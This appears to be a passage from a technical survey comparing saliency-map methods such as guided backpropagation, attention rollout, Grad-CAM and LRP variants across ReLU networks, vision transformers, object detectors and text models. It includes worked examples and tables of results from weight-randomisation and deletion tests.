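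With the same network and scans, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout maps were clearly more faithful by this measure when they were tied to the chosen output. Averaging may account for only some of the difference, because the class-independent versions also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals dropped negative ones. Plain attention rollout, which uses no class information, still reached 0.413. A map without class information can therefore highlight much of what a network needs, but adding that information can improve it.

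## Whether the findings hold for transformers, object detectors and text models

The proofs of why some maps ignore later layers assume a ReLU network, and the proof of image recovery also assumes small local filters. Many current networks have neither. Transformers, for example, usually replace the ReLU with a smoother function and let any part of a picture affect any other. Attention rollout, a popular way to draw maps for transformers, gives the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain, a weakness like that of guided backpropagation.

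### Smooth activations and object detectors

A ReLU is either on or off, so a backward pass can apply that on/off pattern as a mask. GELU, a common replacement in transformers, has no such mask because it multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Its curve resembles a ReLU's but bends gradually near zero and dips to about −0.17. If GELU replaces every ReLU, a program that implements guided backpropagation by changing the gradient rule at each ReLU changes nothing and returns the ordinary gradient.

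Smoother activation functions also make gradients less noisy. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of an Inception network with softplus, another smooth function. The maps then predicted much more accurately how small changes to the picture would affect the output.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) randomised the weights of three detectors, starting from the output, and compared maps for 15 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, so a map can explain either the object's class or the position of one side of the box. One of the detectors, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, and guided backpropagation behaved like the gradient on it.

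They rated the changes by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random detector's map looked like an edge detector's output. Higher totals meant greater sensitivity to the weights.

| | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. For guided backpropagation, this is partly because it was effectively a different method on EfficientDet-D0. Guided backpropagation's low score on Faster R-CNN came largely from a checkerboard pattern, which also kept the SSIM high. In their results section, the researchers pass every method because all the maps changed in some way, but in their conclusion they pass only the maps for EfficientDet-D0.

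### What changes with attention

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Most versions add a class token, which belongs to no patch and from which the final layer computes the class scores. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, attention compares every token with every other and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out biases and normalisation, token $i$ becomes

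$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vx_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $V$ is a learned matrix that determines what token $j$ passes on. The first term is a skip connection. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately and adds its output too. The running sum that each token carries from block to block is called the residual stream.

The proof of image recovery gives little reason to expect a clear picture from this design, even with ReLUs. A colour patch contains 768 numbers, so keeping the error to 0.1 would take about 77,000 filters by Nie and colleagues' formula, whereas ViT-B/16 has 768. The two-layer networks usually have four times as many hidden units as a token has numbers, which would only guarantee an error of 0.5 or less. The patches also don't overlap, so errors from neighbouring patches can't cancel. Guided backpropagation recovered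 the image in ResNet-50, which has skip connections, so those are not the obstacle.

The rank-1 theorem requires non-negative shares of relevance. Transformers normalise their tokens, which makes many of their values negative, and a negative value times a positive weight is a negative contribution. The positive-only rule for ReLU networks keeps positive weights, so it can produce negative shares in transformers. A rule that keeps positive contributions instead would meet the theorem's condition.

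Skip connections would slow the convergence without preventing it. In the earlier example with two units per layer, each layer halved the gap between two maps. If half the relevance passed through a skip connection, each layer would leave three quarters of the gap. After four layers, 32% of the gap would remain instead of 6%.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 for transformers that process text, as an estimate of how information flows from the input words to the later layers. Researchers later applied it to vision transformers, where the tokens stand for patches instead of words. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) gives the steps for pictures:

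1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel.
2. Add the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and rescale each row to add up to 1.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together.
4. Take the class token's row, arrange its patch scores in a grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

With $A_l$ for the averaged attention matrix of layer $l$, the calculation is

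$$R_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I)\,R_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I.$$

Suppose there are two patches and every layer has the same matrix after step 2, with rows for the class token, the first patch and the second patch:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.2\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer, the class token's scores for the two patches are 0.3 and 0.1. After two layers they are 0.4 and 0.2, and after 12 layers they are 0.35 and 0.45, so the second patch now scores higher than the first. By then all three rows are the same to two decimal places.

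*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes rollout as a Markov chain. Rollout's matrices have no negative entries, so the rank-1 theorem explains the convergence. As with the positive-only rule, the layers nearest the input determine the limit. Convergence is slow if tokens attend mostly to themselves. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) describe the related problem that rollout often makes all tokens look about equally important.

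*There is More to Attention* (2025) points out that rollout uses no information from the output layer, so it is insensitive to the class even without the theorem. The formula contains only attention weights, which the network computes before it has any class scores, so the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" are identical. Randomising the classifier, the first step of a cascade, doesn't change the map. Randomising the matrix $V$ and the two-layer network in the last block doesn't change it either, because they act after the last attention weights are fixed.

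Plain rollout is thus similar to guided backpropagation. Both trace how an image activates the trained layers, and neither distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. Rollout also treats a patch with a high attention weight as important, even if $Vx_j$ is close to zero and the patch passes on almost nothing.

Researchers who use rollout can defend it in the same way as guided backpropagation. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies rollout to bird photographs and argues that a map without class information still helps show where the network attends, because each photograph has a single labelled object.

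### Maps that add the class

One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. *There is More to Attention* replaces each head's matrix $A$ with

$$A\odot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A}+I,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gradient is the rate at which the score of class $c$ would rise if one token paid more attention to another. It therefore takes account of what the other token passes on and how the later layers use it.

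LRP needs new rules for attention because the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and the value vector $Vx_j$ that it multiplies both depend on the input. For a product $av$, gradient times input gives each factor a score of $av$, so the scores add up to twice the output. A rule that conserves relevance has to divide $av$ between the two factors. AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to the attention weights and passes it back to the query-key comparisons that produced them. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?*, standard LRP rules often fail on vision transformers because of these interactions between tokens.

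*HiLRP* (2026) introduces another variant and compares 14 methods on ten architectures. It finds no earlier method that is reliable on every family of vision transformer. It judges the methods by conservation and by agreement with Shapley values, because a common faithfulness score was indistinguishable from noise. Agreement with Shapley values is more informative, since a map can conserve relevance and still assign it to the wrong parts of the input.

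On ViT-B/16, Su and Luo compared plain rollout with three methods that use the class. They set all 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from the highest-scored patch down and once from the lowest-scored up, and took the difference between the areas under the two performance curves. A larger difference is better, and a random map should score about zero.

| Map | ImageNet | Pascal VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
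|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| LRP combined with attention gradients | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

AG-CAM weights attention by class gradients. BiCAM, Su and Luo's own method, also includes what each token passes on and keeps negative scores. Rollout was somewhat worse than the others on ImageNet and far worse on photographs with two classes of object, as one would expect of a map that shows everything the network responds to. The methods differ in other ways too, but the difference in how they use the class best explains why the gap was wider on the two-class photographs.

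Rollout did much better in one industrial study. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested explanations on maps of defects on silicon wafers, each with a single label. When they removed pixels by zeroing them, rollout on a small vision transformer had an area under the deletion curve of 0.211 (lower is better), against 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM on three other networks. They suggest that a saliency map is more faithful when it is computed from the quantities the network uses to route information.

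The comparison changes both the network and the method, so it can't show that rollout is the better method for a given transformer. The ranking of the networks also reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. RISE, which uses only the network's outputs, scored about 0.1 on every network and did better than all the other maps.

A transformer called HiT provides a more direct comparison, because its class scores divide exactly among the patches. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduces the model, in which only the class token can attend to other tokens, so patch tokens exchange no information through attention. The class token adds up what the patches pass to it, which lets the final layer score each patch's contribution separately. The restriction lowers accuracy on ImageNet to 75.0%, compared with 81.1% for a standard transformer of the same depth.

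On HiT, the model's own map of exact contributions scored an area under the curve of 0.57 in an ImageNet insertion test that started from a blank picture, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for rollout (higher is better). Rollout mostly showed edges and the general shape of the object. HiT's map is still not a complete account of the prediction, because removing one patch also changes the attention that the others receive.

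### Randomisation tests on vision transformers

When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* randomised HiT's parameters from the output down, the correlation between the maps before and after fell below 0.5 at the classifier and then levelled off. The drop follows from HiT's design, because the classifier scores every patch's contribution. Plain rollout on the same network would have given a correlation of exactly 1 at that step.

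*qZACH-ViT* randomised all the weights of a small transformer for medical images and compared the maps for 28 examples. The table also gives the area under the deletion curve from a separate test of 1,200 explanations per method.

| Map | Rank correlation after randomisation | Overlap of top 10% | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.279 |
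| Integrated gradients | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.310 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.341 |
| Random map | | | 0.376 |

Unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.10. By rank correlation and overlap, plain rollout changed less than any other method tested, but it still changed a great deal. By cosine similarity, gradient-weighted rollout changed less than plain rollout (1.000 against 0.861). The gradient-weighted map must therefore be almost flat, so its good deletion score depends on small differences between patches.

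This network has only about 250,000 parameters and no class token, so the result may not carry over to larger transformers. Randomising all the parameters at once also changes the attention weights directly, which makes the test easy for rollout to pass. No one seems to have published a cascading randomisation test of plain rollout, which would show how much the attention layers near the output matter.

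Cascades do exist for other transformer maps. In *Playing the network backward*, the maps that changed most on ViT-B/16 came from the gradient, SmoothGrad and GAE (a gradient-weighted attention method). The paper adds that their sensitivity "does not imply that they are faithful". *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised attention layers in a small transformer from the top down and reports that this destroyed its maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports visible changes in another kind of map on ViT-B/16. The last two papers judged the changes by eye.

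The broadest comparison of architectures is in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, from May 2026. Cedro and Chlebus trained networks on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs with outlines of the animals. They replaced the weights of ten randomly chosen layers with random values and measured the change in each map as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, using 32 pictures for each of three random seeds. Feature permutation, the last column, swaps patches between pictures and records how much the network's performance drops.

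| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The transformers' maps clearly depend on the weights. They changed less than the maps of the pretrained ResNet-50, the fairest comparison because both transformers were also pretrained on large photograph collections. But ten layers are a much smaller share of a large transformer than of a ResNet, so the difference may not come from attention.

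The same study measured how well the maps located the animal. For each photograph, it selected the highest-scored pixels, as many as the animal's outline contained, and calculated the fraction that fell inside the outline. The outlines covered 30% of the picture on average, so a random map would score about 0.30. All five maps for ViT-B/16 scored between 0.31 and 0.35, although the network classified the photographs almost perfectly. The maps were therefore barely better than chance at locating the animal, even though they changed a great deal with the weights. A faithful map could score low if the network used only a small part of the animal, but the result provides no evidence that sensitivity to weights makes a map better at locating objects.

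Grad-CAM has another problem on these transformers. The study applied it to the tokens after the attention step of the last block. No information passes from the patch tokens to the class token after that step, so changing a patch token doesn't affect the class score and its gradient is zero. Any weighting by class must come from the class token's own gradient. This may be why Grad-CAM located the animal less well on ViT-B/16 (0.31) than on the pretrained ResNet-50 (0.46).

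Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining makes maps depend more on learned weights but does not consistently improve their location scores. Across three datasets, 30 of 60 comparisons between pretrained and untrained starting points were significant, and 15 favoured each. However, they ran the randomisation test only on the pet photographs. On those photographs, every significant difference for ResNet-50 favoured the pretrained version, so the maps that depended more on learned weights also had better location scores. The mixed results came from chest X-rays and from a second pretrained network that had not trained properly on two of the datasets.

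### Text models

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, a text transformer they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared it with an Inception network for photographs. They randomised the parameters of both networks from the output down, with ten draws per layer. They also computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

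For photographs, multiplying by the input made a large difference. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the originals was about half as high. For text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero with or without it, because a language model represents each word by a vector of hundreds of numbers, and the explanation adds up their scores to get one score per word. With random weights, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the input affects the typical size of a word's score only through the length of the word's vector. In the map of a photograph, the brightness of each pixel remains visible.

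They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for photographs. Part of that difference comes from using SSIM for photographs and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation with signs kept for both, the typical value fell to about zero after the first layer was randomised. The firmer conclusion is that text explanations lack the visible outlines that make a random network's map of a photograph look sensible.

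There seem to be no published weight-randomisation tests of attribution methods on large language models. A simpler test, without random weights, would be to explain two possible next words for the same prompt and compare the maps, as Sixt and colleagues did with two classes. Plain rollout would fail this test because it would produce the same map for both words.

Rollout has a further problem in language models that read from left to right, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so any score that reaches it in the multiplication stays there. Suppose the second token divides its attention equally between the first token and itself. After adding the skip connection, it keeps 75% of its score in each layer and passes 25% to the first. It has 3% left after 12 layers and 0.01% after 32. Rollout could produce almost the same map for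 a trained model and a random one, with nearly all the importance on the first token of the prompt.
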